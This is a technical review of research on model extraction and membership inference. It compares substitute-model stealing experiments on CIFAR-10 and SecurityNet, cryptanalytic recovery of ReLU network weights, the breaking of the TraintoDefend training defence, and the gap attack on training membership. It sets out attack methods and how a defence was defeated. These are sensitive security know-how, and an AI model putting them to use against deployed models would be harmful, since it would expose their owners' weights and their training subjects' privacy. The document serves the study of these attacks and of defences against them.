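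The choice of queries may matter too. A well-trained classifier tends to be almost certain about its own training images, so its output for such an image may contain little information beyond the correct label. In that case, each SecurityNet attack was nearly the same as training a ResNet-18 on 25,000 correctly labelled photographs, and the choice of target made little difference, which would explain why the CIFAR-10 copies were so similar. It might also explain the negative trend, if the less accurate targets were less certain and their outputs therefore contained more information about which classes resemble each other.

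*ML-Doctor* suggests the same mechanism for one of its results. Attackers who queried with the target's training images got less faithful copies than attackers who used other images from the same dataset (52.5% against 66.3% for SimpleCNN on STL10). But the attackers with training images also had 30% fewer images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of certainty.

A simple control is to train the same substitute on the true labels and measure how much the target's answers improve its accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues did this on ImageNet with a target that had learned from a billion Instagram images. They counted a prediction as correct if the true class was among the five most probable. A 200-layer ResNet trained on a tenth of the ImageNet training images scored 83.5% with the true labels and 84.8% with the target's probabilities, so the substitute could reach most of its accuracy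 without the target. Zhang and colleagues report no such control, so it is unclear how much of their attack accuracy came from the targets.

### Adversarial training

Most of SecurityNet's security models come from research on adversarial examples, so the weak cluster may contain models that researchers carefully trained to resist altered images, which made them somewhat less accurate. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to inadequate training, but they sorted the models by accuracy, not by training method.

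Adversarial training can change how easily a target is copied even when its accuracy barely changes. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) compared an ordinary SVHN classifier with eight versions retrained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images. All nine had test accuracies between 96.1% and 96.6%. The attacker queried them with shrunken ImageNet photographs and trained a substitute with a different architecture on the probabilities they returned.

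With 15,000 queries, the copy of the ordinary target reached 57.2% accuracy, and copies of the adversarially trained targets reached 59.4% to 65.4%. With 50,000 queries, the advantage was smaller, with the copy of the ordinary target at 84.3% and the other copies at 84.1% to 86.8%. Fidelity followed the same pattern.

So adversarial training could have produced the faithful copies in SecurityNet's weak cluster, and therefore the positive correlation, even without under-training. But this is only a possibility, because Khaled and colleagues' targets lost no accuracy and so are not a close match for the weak security models. To separate the two explanations, a study would need to compare weak targets that had adversarial training with weak targets whose ordinary training stopped early or used poor settings.

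### Later experiments

The closest experiments from 2025 are much smaller than SecurityNet and were not designed to replicate it. In *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack* (2025), the most accurate Fashion-MNIST target also gave the most accurate copy. Oliynyk and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 targets with accuracies from 91.8% to 97.1%, about the same range as SecurityNet's benchmark models. Yet with pretrained substitutes and 45,000 queries, the more accurate targets gave the more faithful copies.

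## Why do other experiments find better-trained classifiers easier to copy?

Oliynyk and colleagues got more faithful copies from more accurate targets. This is largely because a substitute reproduces a target's correct answers far more reliably than its mistakes, and an accurate target makes few mistakes. But the pattern held only when the substitute was pretrained and the queries were real photographs. It disappeared or reversed in their other experiments, which helps explain why Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on SecurityNet.

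The experiments in *Attackers Can Do Better* targeted three CIFAR-10 classifiers. SimpleNet, a network with about 5 million weights, was the least accurate, at 91.76%. The other two were ResNet-34 networks with about 21 million weights each, which reached 93.61% when trained from random weights and 97.14% when trained from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Oliynyk and colleagues ran 180 attacks on each target, varying the substitute's architecture, the source of the query images, the number of queries (from 1,000 to 45,000) and how they chose them. The targets returned only labels.

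### Correct answers are easier to copy than mistakes

In the simplest comparison, the substitute had the same architecture as the target and the attacker sent 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

| Target | Target's accuracy | Correct answers matched | Wrong answers matched | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.76% | 94.83% | 43.57% | 90.61% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.61% | 98.44% | 21.13% | 93.50% |
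| ResNet-34, pretrained | 97.14% | 98.18% | 51.40% | 96.84% |

If a is the target's accuracy, c the share of its correct answers that the copy matches, and w the share of its wrong answers that the copy matches, then

Fidelity = a·c + (1 − a)·w

Suppose an attack has c = 95% and w = 45% against every target. Its fidelity is 84.5% against a target with 79% accuracy and 91.5% against a target with 93% accuracy, although the attack is no better. Each extra point of target accuracy adds c − w points of fidelity, which is half a point here.

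Mistakes are hard to copy partly because they depend on chance. Jagielski and colleagues measured this on Fashion-MNIST with a target that was about 90% accurate. They repeatedly trained copies on the target's answers, changing only the random starting weights and order of the training images, and got a fidelity of 93.4%. Even copies that shared the target's starting weights and image order reached only 93.7%, because graphics processors introduce small random differences. Agreement was easiest on typical examples of each class. A target is more likely to be wrong on atypical ones, so chance probably affects its mistakes most.

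Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with the target's exact training set could not exceed about 93.4%. That limit is specific to their dataset and training method, since some of the CIFAR-10 copies in the table exceeded it.

Copies with similar fidelity can also differ from one another. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) copied classifiers that make predictions about people from US census data, such as whether they earn more than $50,000. They made 5,000 variants of each copy at each of ten settings by randomly switching off a small share of its units. On the income task, even at the mildest settings, at least one variant gave a conflicting prediction for between 20% and 74% of people. These figures make the problem sound worse than it is, because one conflicting variant among thousands is enough for a person to be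 counted. The variant that differed most from the reference copy gave a different prediction for about 8% to 10% of people. That is still a lot for someone using the copy to work out how the target would treat a particular person.

The comparison in the table exaggerates the effect of the target's accuracy because the substitute changed along with the target. The substitute was a SimpleNet trained from scratch for the SimpleNet target, but a pretrained ResNet-34 for both ResNet-34 targets. If c and w had been the same for the most accurate target as for SimpleNet, its copy's fidelity would have been 93.4%, 2.8 points above the SimpleNet copy's. The actual difference was 6.2 points. The rest came from higher match rates, which were probably due in part to the stronger substitute.

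### Does the target's accuracy cap fidelity?

Oliynyk and colleagues call the target's accuracy a limiting factor and point out that fidelity never exceeds it in the comparison above. This is a tendency and not a bound. When they attacked SimpleNet with a pretrained ResNet-34 instead, fidelity reached 91.95%, slightly above the target's accuracy of 91.76%. Out of 10,000 test images, the copy matched 9,035 of the target's 9,176 correct answers and repeated 160 of its 824 mistakes, which makes 9,195 agreements. Fidelity exceeds the target's accuracy whenever the mistakes that the copy repeats outnumber the correct answers that it misses:

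(1 − a)·w > a·(1 − c)

In this case the numbers are 160 and 141. In other experiments, the copies' fidelity exceeded the supposed cap by more. Jagielski and colleagues' copies had 93.4% fidelity to a target with 90% accuracy, and in *ML-Doctor* a copy had 90.7% fidelity to a face classifier with 81.8% accuracy.

There is a bigger problem with treating high fidelity as a sign that a target was easy to steal. Here are the results for all three targets when the substitute is always a pretrained ResNet-34 and the queries are the same 45,000 CIFAR-10 images:

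| Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 91.76% | 96.29% | 91.95% |
| 93.61% | 96.67% | 93.50% |
| 97.14% | 96.49% | 96.84% |

The copies are about equally accurate whichever target supplied the labels, and two of them are better classifiers than the targets they came from. A thief who wanted a working product would have gained nothing by choosing the best target. Fidelity rises anyway, because two models that are both nearly always right must nearly always agree. If the copy's accuracy is b, then

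fidelity ≥ a + b − 1

A network with 96.5% accuracy that had never received an answer from any of these targets would still agree with the most accurate target on at least 93.6% of the test images and with the least accurate on at least 88.3%. This minimum rises by 5.4 points from the least accurate target to the most accurate, while the measured fidelity rises by 4.9. The differences in the targets' accuracy alone could therefore account for the whole trend in this table.

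Copies of language models also rank differently on accuracy than on fidelity. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares six attacks with 1,000 queries each. The copy whose responses were most similar to the target's was not the one that did best on test tasks. The copy made by another attack, Model Leeching, came close to the best task accuracy but had the lowest similarity, probably because the attack trains the copy only on the answers it extracts from the target's responses.

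### Where the trend reverses

Oliynyk and colleagues also tried two weaker sources of queries. One was CINIC-10, a collection of photographs from the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 that turned out to be harder to classify. The other was synthetic images they made with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. The table gives fidelity after 45,000 queries.

| Query images | Substitute | 91.76% target | 93.61% target | 97.14% target |
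|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimpleNet, from scratch | 90.61% | 91.41% | 90.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34, pretrained | 91.95% | 93.50% | 96.84% |
| CINIC-10 | SimpleNet, from scratch | 86.38% | 85.98% | 81.73% |
| CINIC-10 | ResNet-34, pretrained | 88.49% | 90.26% | 93.25% |
| Synthetic | SimpleNet, from scratch | 68.35% | 68.34% | 51.01% |
| Synthetic | ResNet-34, pretrained | 80.88% | 77.44% | 76.38% |

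Fidelity rises steadily with the target's accuracy in only two of the six rows, both of which use a pretrained substitute and real photographs. The trend reverses most sharply in the fifth row, where fidelity is 17 points lower for the most accurate target than for the least accurate one.

Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that attackers do best when they train the substitute the way the owner trained the target, either from scratch or from pretrained weights. The SimpleNet rows fit this conclusion, but SimpleNet was both the smallest substitute and the only one to start from random weights, so its size could explain those results instead. The conclusion also doesn't fit the last row, in which the pretrained substitute did worst against the pretrained target.

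They also suggest that shared training makes mistakes easier to copy, since the pretrained ResNet-34 repeated only 21% of the mistakes of the target trained from scratch. But their figures imply that SimpleNet substitutes with CIFAR-10 queries repeated between 44% and 48% of every target's mistakes, including the pretrained target's. A simpler explanation is that a less accurate copy makes more mistakes, and some of them coincide with the target's because certain images are misclassified by most networks.

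For synthetic images, the explanation may be that they are too easy to classify. The attacker generated them from prompts such as "cat photo", and so already knew which class each image should belong to. The most accurate target gave the expected label for 96.78% of the held-out synthetic images, compared with 88.46% for SimpleNet. Its labels therefore added very little to what the attacker knew, while SimpleNet's unexpected labels may have contained some information about its class boundaries. Oliynyk and colleagues found the result surprising and did not test this explanation.

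An attacker might not notice the failure. One ResNet-18 copy of the best target had 97.5% fidelity on the attacker's held-out synthetic images, but only 74% on the real test set.

When the queries are harder photographs, a strong substitute benefits from a better-trained target. The better target labels more of the CINIC-10 images correctly, which gives the substitute better training data. As the targets improved, the accuracy of the ResNet-34 substitutes rose from 88.73% to 93.28%, whereas it stayed flat with CIFAR-10 queries.

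### What the attacker already has

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that the attacker's own data matter more than how the attacker chooses queries, and that the target mostly labels those data. Their CIFAR-10 target was 95.54% accurate. An attacker who had a random 10% of the target's training images and received the target's probabilities for them trained a copy that was 79.21% accurate. With 50% of the images, the copy reached 92.09%.

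The same substitute did about as well when trained on the target's labels as when trained on the true ones. The target's probabilities improved accuracy by about 4 points when the attacker had few images, but this advantage vanished as the number of images grew. Extra queries from other sources also helped little once the attacker had good data. An attacker with half of the training data gained at most 1.4 points from them on CIFAR-10 and at most 0.6 points on a language task.

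Oliynyk and colleagues' results also show that data matters. With 10,000 queries and a ResNet-18 substitute, fidelity to the 93.61% target was 91.0% with CIFAR-10 images, 84.7% with CINIC-10 and 73.4% with synthetic images. The most effective way of choosing synthetic images raised the last figure to 78.6%, a gain of about 5 points, compared with almost 18 from using real CIFAR-10 images instead.

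If the target is only a source of labels, its training affects the copy's accuracy only by changing how many of the attacker's images the target labels correctly. Most well-trained classifiers label close to 100% of their own training images correctly, which would explain why the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 copies hardly depended on the target. It can't explain why SecurityNet's copies got worse as the targets improved. Shafran and colleagues also studied only accuracy, so we can't tell from their experiments whether an attacker who wants to copy the target's mistakes could get the labels elsewhere.

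### How well the attacker trains the substitute

A substitute can be badly trained for the same reasons as a target. Jagielski and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 target and the number of queries fixed and changed only how they trained the substitute. With 4,000 queries, ordinary supervised training gave 87.37% fidelity, while MixMatch, which also learns from unlabeled images by guessing their labels, gave 93.99%. With only 250 queries, MixMatch reached 88.79%, still more than supervised training with 4,000. MixMatch did require the attacker to have the rest of the CIFAR-10 training images, but not their labels.

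That 6.6-point difference is larger than the difference between the easiest and hardest targets for any one substitute with CIFAR-10 queries in Oliynyk and colleagues' table. An evaluator who trains substitutes carelessly could easily miss an effect of the target's training, or find one that would disappear with better substitutes.

The best architecture for the substitute also depends on the amount of data. Against the 93.61% target with 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, ResNet-18 reached 82.5% fidelity and the larger ResNet-34 only 78.7%. With 45,000 queries, ResNet-34 was ahead by 0.1 points. This is another reason to doubt Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that larger substitutes don't help, besides the possibly inadequate training of their WRN-50.

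The clearest sign that SecurityNet's copies were poorly trained is that Shafran and colleagues got a much more accurate copy under similar conditions. In both studies, the attacker had half of the CIFAR-10 training images and received probabilities from targets with about 95% accuracy. SecurityNet's copies reached about 76% accuracy, while Shafran and colleagues' copy reached 92%.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

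Stealing a model with a substitute is very similar to knowledge distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", usually to get a model that is cheaper to run. Distillation researchers noticed years ago that a better teacher can produce a worse student, a problem they call the capacity gap.

In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) trained a ResNet-18 student on ImageNet with three different teachers. As the teachers' error fell from 30.2% to 23.9%, the student's rose slightly, from 30.6% to 31.0%. On CIFAR-10, they measured how often student and teacher gave different labels (1 minus fidelity). For one small student, disagreement on test images rose from 4.05% to 4.81% as the teacher got larger. They concluded that the students were too small to imitate the largest teachers.

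They also tested whether accurate teachers put too much probability on their top answer, which might explain SecurityNet's negative trend. They softened the probabilities so that the unlikely classes counted for more, but larger teachers still produced worse students. This is evidence against the explanation, although these students were also trained on the true labels, which SecurityNet's substitutes were not.

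Their most relevant experiment varied how long they trained the teacher and kept its architecture the same. A large DenseNet trained for 200 epochs had an error of 4.3% on CIFAR-10, and its student had an error of 8.8%, no better than a student trained without a teacher. When they trained the DenseNet for only 50 epochs, its error rose to 5.4% but its student's fell to 8.0%. *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?* (2019) reports a similar result on CIFAR-100, where a teacher trained for 80 epochs gave a better student than the same network trained for 40, 120, 160 or 200. So more training can make a model more accurate but less useful to someone training a small network on its outputs.

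Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the capacity gap on a much larger scale, with language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. Their students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, on text that the teacher had not trained on, which makes the set-up closer to stealing. They fitted a formula with this structure:

student's loss = teacher's loss + the student's shortfall in imitating the teacher

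The loss here measures how badly a model predicts real text. Improving the teacher lowers the teacher's loss, but it can also widen the gap between the student's loss and the teacher's, and beyond some point the gap grows by more than the teacher's loss falls. That point depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student would reach by training on the text directly. A large enough student with enough data matches any teacher's loss. In every case, the student's probabilities differed more from the teacher's as the teacher improved.

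Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training data mattered only through their effect on the teacher's loss. They describe the gap between teacher and student as a difference in ability to learn, which includes how well training finds a good solution. They treat a difference in size as a special case. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had reported a simpler rule, that the best teacher is about two and a half times as large as the student. That rule doesn't predict the effect of training the same teacher for longer. *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (2026) is closer to Busbridge and colleagues' view, since it treats the choice of teacher as a compromise between how well the teacher generalises and how far ahead of the student it is.

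Someone who copies a commercial language model often gets only its text, without probabilities. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, tested this case by training small models on the written reasoning of larger ones. They saw signs of a capacity gap in eight of the eleven tasks on which distillation worked when they compared teachers of 14 billion and 72 billion weights, but in only two of ten when they compared a teacher that reasons briefly with one that reasons at length. When the teachers differed greatly in performance, the stronger one produced students that were better or about as good.

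The stronger teachers helped mainly by solving more problems, which gave the student more examples to learn from. This resembles Shafran and colleagues' account of the target as a source of labels. But Kajitsuka and colleagues discarded the teacher's wrong answers, which an attacker can't do without knowing the correct answers.

### Why SecurityNet came out the other way

The two stealing experiments differed in almost every respect.

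| | Zhang and colleagues | Oliynyk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 389 public models, five datasets | 3 models, CIFAR-10 only |
| Answers | Probabilities | Labels |
| Substitute | Mainly ResNet-18, fixed 30-epoch recipe | SimpleNet from scratch; ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 pretrained; settings tuned |
| Accuracy of CIFAR-10 copies | About 74% to 79% | About 90% to 97% with 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries |

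The choice of metric explains part of the disagreement. Oliynyk and colleagues emphasise fidelity, which rises almost automatically with the target's accuracy when the copies are good, while Zhang and colleagues mostly report attack accuracy. But using the same metric would not reconcile the results, because fidelity and attack accuracy were almost perfectly correlated across all the targets in SecurityNet, and Oliynyk and colleagues found that attack accuracy stayed flat with CIFAR-10 queries rather than falling.

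Task difficulty doesn't fully explain the disagreement either, because SecurityNet's negative trend also appeared on CIFAR-10, which both studies used. The trend was strongest on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which are harder than any dataset in the other study and leave a small substitute further behind its target.

The experiments may disagree because they differ in c, the share of the target's correct answers that the copy matches. A copy with 76% accuracy can match at most 80% of the correct answers of a target with 95% accuracy, whereas the copies in the matched comparison matched at least 94.8%. Suppose that c is 80% and that w, the share of the target's wrong answers that the copy matches, is 40%. Raising the target's accuracy from 92% to 97% then raises fidelity from 76.8% to 78.8%. But if c also drops to 76% because the better target is harder to imitate, fidelity falls to 74.9%. With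 a weak substitute, better training of the target can therefore lower fidelity slightly instead of raising it slightly, which is roughly what the distillation experiments would lead one to expect.

One group's substitutes were stronger, probably in large part because of pretraining. Zhang and colleagues mention in a footnote that an earlier attack copied bird classifiers better than theirs did because its targets and substitutes both started from ImageNet weights. This implies that their own substitutes started from random weights. The nearest equivalent in the other study is the SimpleNet substitutes, which also started from random weights. For those substitutes, the most accurate target was the hardest to copy with each of the three kinds of query image.

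The most likely explanation for the conflict is therefore that better training makes a classifier harder to copy when the attacker has a weak substitute or poor data, but no harder, or even easier, when the attacker has a strong substitute and suitable photographs. The evidence for the claim about stronger attackers is thin, because Oliynyk and colleagues had only three targets, and the two with the same architecture differed in pretraining as well as accuracy. The pretrained target started from ImageNet weights, as did the substitutes that copied it best, so that shared start, rather than its accuracy, may explain some of its apparent vulnerability.

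## Do attacks that recover exact weights behave the same on trained networks?

Attacks that recover exact weights usually take longer on networks trained on real images than on networks trained on random numbers, and some early successes relied on the random-number kind. These attacks calculate the weights instead of training a substitute, so they aren't affected by the chance differences between training runs that limit a substitute's fidelity. The target's training still matters, mainly because it affects how often the network's units switch on and off.

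### How weight recovery works

The attacks apply to networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. With weights w, bias b and input x:

unit's output = max(0, w·x + b)

The unit is on when the total is positive and off otherwise. As the input moves in a straight line, the network's numerical outputs change at a constant rate until a unit switches, which changes the rate and bends the output. In a network with one hidden layer, the rate changes by v·w, where v is the output layer's weight on the unit. An attacker who measures the bend therefore learns the unit's weights up to an unknown multiple.

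The size of that multiple doesn't matter, because doubling a unit's weights and bias and halving v leaves every answer the same. Its sign does matter, because it determines on which side of the switching point the unit is on. The bend alone can't settle the sign, since

max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t

Flipping a unit's sign changes the output only by a linear term and leaves the bend the same, so the attacker has to find the sign separately. The attacker then uses the completed layer to recover the next one, so an early mistake corrupts the recovery of every later layer.

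The attacker normally has to know the target's architecture and be able to query it with any input. The original attacks also need very precise numerical outputs. The queries can be random noise, so the attacker doesn't need images that resemble the target's training data.

### Targets trained on random data

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, recovered 100,480 weights from a network with one hidden layer, using about 3 million queries. Their largest target with two or three hidden layers had only 4,020 weights. They trained all their targets on random numbers, so none had learned a useful task. This kind of attack first recovers the weights up to scale and sign, then determines the signs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues later found a much faster way to do the second step and tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers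 of 256 units, where it took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. They did not test the first step because they assumed that it took comparatively little time.

Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, combined the two methods in one program and found the opposite. With the faster method for signs, recovering the weights takes nearly all of the time. They also argue that some reported improvements came from unfair comparisons. Earlier work had compared networks trained on random data with ones trained on standard benchmarks, and networks of different sizes and depths. It had also mixed random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of training or of the attack.

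The table shows their average times for the second layer of networks with two hidden layers.

| Units per hidden layer | Weights, random data | Weights, MNIST | Signs, random data | Signs, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.4 s | 12.8 s | 0.25 s | 0.26 s |
| 16 | 7.2 s | 19.2 s | 0.60 s | 0.67 s |
| 32 | 22.6 s | 98.1 s | 2.07 s | 2.00 s |
| 64 | 135.3 s | 496.2 s | 7.17 s | 6.32 s |

Recovering the weights took longer on MNIST at every width, while recovering the signs took about the same time. Foerster and colleagues attribute the slowdown to trained networks having more weights close to zero and more units that are rarely on, which makes it harder to find inputs that switch those units.

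The size of the difference is uncertain because the MNIST networks in the table were trained with a different seed from the random-data networks, which is one of the faults that Foerster and colleagues criticise. When they trained the 64-unit MNIST network with the other seed, recovering its weights took 4,650 seconds instead of 496. That ninefold difference is larger than any in the table between MNIST and random-data networks. The MNIST targets with two hidden layers ranged from 67% to 94% in accuracy, but they also differed in width, so the experiment can't show whether better-trained targets are harder to extract.

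Foerster and colleagues also report that the recovered signs were correct more often for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than for networks trained on random data. But the weights took longer to recover when networks were trained on real data, so a test of signs alone is poor evidence about full extraction. The paper's CIFAR-10 results cover only signs.

A few wrong signs can make a copy's predictions differ substantially from the original network's. Foerster and colleagues reversed the sign of one unit in the second layer of a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 units, and agreement with the original network's predictions fell to 94.5%. With five reversed units, it fell to between 55% and 68%. During an attack, even one wrong sign stops the attacker from recovering the next layer.

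In their main result, Foerster and colleagues extracted an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 units in 98 minutes. The paper reports 16,721 weights and biases for this network, although layers of those sizes would have 54,465. Foerster and colleagues timed each layer separately and assumed that the attacker had already recovered the earlier layers correctly, so the 98 minutes is not the time of one complete attack. Deeper networks were much harder to extract. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of only 16 units, 36 hours of computing recovered six of the 16 units in the fourth layer and none in the eighth.

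### Units that are almost always on

Many services return only a label, so the attacker can't measure how fast the outputs change and has to look for bends in the boundary between two labels. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes an early attack of this kind on trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that separated two classes and had just two hidden units. In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented a label-only attack that they said runs in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

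Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, point out that this claim assumes that every unit is on about as often as it is off. If a unit is on for a share p of random inputs, the chance that two random inputs find it in different states is

2p(1 − p)

Ito and colleagues collected a million bends and found that each unit's share of them was roughly proportional to this number. The number is 0.5 for a unit that is on for half of inputs, and about 0.000002 for a unit that is off for only one input in a million, so an attacker would find bends for the second unit about 250,000 times less often.

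Such units occur in accurate networks. Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks with 256 units per hidden layer, which averaged 94.7% accuracy on MNIST and 84.8% on Fashion-MNIST. How often the most one-sided units in each layer switched fell exponentially with depth. They describe the same pattern in an untrained network, so depth is at least part of the cause.

Units that are always off don't harm the attack, because they contribute nothing to the network's output. A unit that is always on affects every output but never produces the bend that would reveal its weights. If the attacker leaves it out, the calculations for the next layer are wrong. When Ito and colleagues left out one such unit in the ninth layer, collecting more bends reduced the errors in the tenth layer only up to a point.

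Their repair uses bends from the next layer to work out what the always-on units contribute together. It doesn't necessarily recover each unit's own weights, so the result is a network that behaves like the target and not an exact copy. Suppose that n units are off with probability at most ε, and m units are on with probability at most ε. Then

probability that the copy gives the right output ≥ 1 − (n + m)·ε

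With 30 such units and an ε of one in a million, the copy is right for at least 99.997% of inputs. This guarantee covers only inputs like those the attacker sampled, which in these experiments were random noise. A unit that never changes state on noise might do so on photographs.

The analysis also assumes that the attacker can locate every bend without numerical error. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that in practice, errors build up from layer to layer, and describe both their attack and the original one as entirely theoretical.

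### Which trained networks have attackers extracted?

*Navigating the Deep* (2025) demonstrated end-to-end extraction of trained networks that return numerical outputs, meaning that the attacker recovers every layer in turn without help. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) was the first to do this for deep trained networks that return only labels. It extracted four small classifiers, each with 16 units per hidden layer and roughly 14,000 weights and biases.

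| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Same label as the target on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.7% |

The attack recovered every unit except those that were on for at most 1% of noise inputs. But Ito and colleagues compared the copies with the targets only on noise, so it is unclear how well they would match on pictures of digits or clothes, where the missing units might be on more often.

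The attack is also far from practical. A service answering a thousand queries a second would need more than three years to answer 106 billion. The attackers in Oliynyk and colleagues' stealing experiments sent at most 45,000 queries, and their ResNet-34 targets had about 1,500 times as many weights as these networks.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues had meanwhile added a full label-only demonstration to their own paper, but they ran it on a network that, as Ito and colleagues explain, had never been trained. Its designers chose weights at right angles to one another and adjusted the biases so that each unit was on for about half of the inputs. The network therefore satisfied the assumption that deep networks tend to violate, and its structure made the signs much easier to find. On a trained CIFAR-10 network, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues tested sign recovery only with access to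 the network's internal state, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

Training can make signs easier or harder to recover, depending on the method and on whether the target returns numbers or labels. Foerster and colleagues recovered signs more reliably from trained networks, but the 2026 experiments by Ito and colleagues complicate that finding. They first tried a simple statistical test for the sign, which worked in the second layer of an untrained network but not in a network trained on MNIST, because training had made many units' weights point in similar directions. After correcting for this, they got 506 of 510 signs right in an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 units. The older label-only method got 337 right from the same data, although it was designed to use at least twice as much.

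None of these studies extracted a CIFAR-10 network of realistic size from its answers alone. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) attacked two CIFAR-10 targets with help an outsider wouldn't have, including the targets' weights and internal values. Their reconstructed networks agreed with the targets on only 56.4% and 58.3% of inputs. The researchers also warn that high agreement wouldn't prove that an attacker had recovered the weights, since many different sets of weights produce the same labels.

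### Can training protect the weights?

If the training data can slow an attack by accident, a developer might try to slow it on purpose. Kurian and Aysu proposed a defence of this kind in 2025, called TraintoDefend. It adds a penalty to the training loss for differences between the weights of chosen pairs of units:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

The sum runs over the chosen pairs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea was that similar units would switch at almost the same inputs, so an attacker measuring one bend would get a mixture of two units' weights. Kurian and Aysu reported that existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

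The attacks did fail, but because they confused measurements of different units. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) examined six protected MNIST networks with between 8 and 64 units per hidden layer. At each of the three smallest step sizes tried, none of about 1.6 million measurements showed two first-layer units switching together. The error came later, when the attack sorted its measurements by unit. It assigned two measurements to the same unit even if only a few of their weights matched, so in the protected networks it grouped all the units as one. With a stricter matching rule, recovery of the first layer's weights rose from 0% to 100% on all six networks.

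An evaluator who ran only the original attack would have wrongly concluded that this way of training hides a network's weights, when it had only exposed a weakness in one step of that attack. Wu and colleagues stopped at the first layer and did not determine the signs, so they haven't shown that an attacker can fully extract a protected network. But Kurian and Aysu had suggested that protecting the first layer alone could be enough, because an attacker needs it to reach the others.

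## Why does overfitting help membership inference, and is it necessary?

A membership attack can work only if the target responds differently to examples it trained on than to other examples, and an overfitted target does so for many examples. Overfitting in the usual sense isn't necessary, though. Researchers have correctly inferred that a few unusual records were used to train classifiers whose training and test accuracy differed by only about one percentage point.

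### The gap attack

The simplest attack needs only the target's label. The attacker calls an example a member if the target classifies it correctly and a non-member otherwise. This catches every member that the target gets right, so the true-positive rate is the training accuracy. It also flags every non-member that the target gets right, so the false-positive rate is the test accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct guesses when half of the candidates are members:

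balanced accuracy = ½ · [training accuracy + (1 − test accuracy)] = ½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

Against a target with 100% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy, the attack is right 60% of the time when half the candidates are members. But it flags 80% of the non-members. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, about 1.25% of the flagged candidates are members, which is hardly better than the 1% expected from picking at random.

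Rezaei and Liu compared this attack, which they call naive, with attacks that learn from the target's probabilities. They made the second kind easy by revealing the membership of most examples to the attacker. The table shows balanced accuracy on their CIFAR-10 targets.

| Target | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap attack, from the formula | Gap attack, as measured | Attack using probabilities |
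|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 91.8% | 77.2% | 57.3% | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| ResNet | 99.4% | 93.9% | 52.8% | 52.6% | 54.1% |
| DenseNet | 100% | 95.5% | 52.3% | 52.5% | 56.1% |

The probabilities added less than four points. On an ImageNet classifier, the attack that used them scored 50.0%, below the gap attack's 54.1%. An attack that scores below the gap attack misses information available from the labels, so its score understates how much the target leaks. Rezaei and Liu's CIFAR-100 results are harder to interpret because they report 72.0% for the gap attack on DenseNet, where the formula gives 58.6%, and don't explain the difference.

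### From accuracy to loss

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2018) proved a more general result in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. They measured success by the attacker's advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The gap attack's advantage equals the accuracy gap.

To extend this to other measures of error, suppose that the target's loss on any example lies between 0 and a known maximum, B. The attacker calculates the loss on a candidate and guesses "member" with probability 1 − loss/B, so a low loss makes that guess more likely. Averaging over members and then over non-members gives

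TPR = 1 − (average training loss) / B

FPR = 1 − (average test loss) / B

advantage = (average test loss − average training loss) / B

If the loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, B is 1 and the attack is the same as the gap attack.

The result assumes that members and non-members come from the same population and that the loss has a maximum. Cross-entropy loss grows without limit as the predicted probability of the true class approaches zero, so an attacker would have to cap it. The formula gives the advantage of one particular attack, so although a large gap guarantees that some attack works, a better attack may exist even when the gap is small. The invented Models A and B, for instance, had the same gap but leaked very different amounts.

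### Following a target through training

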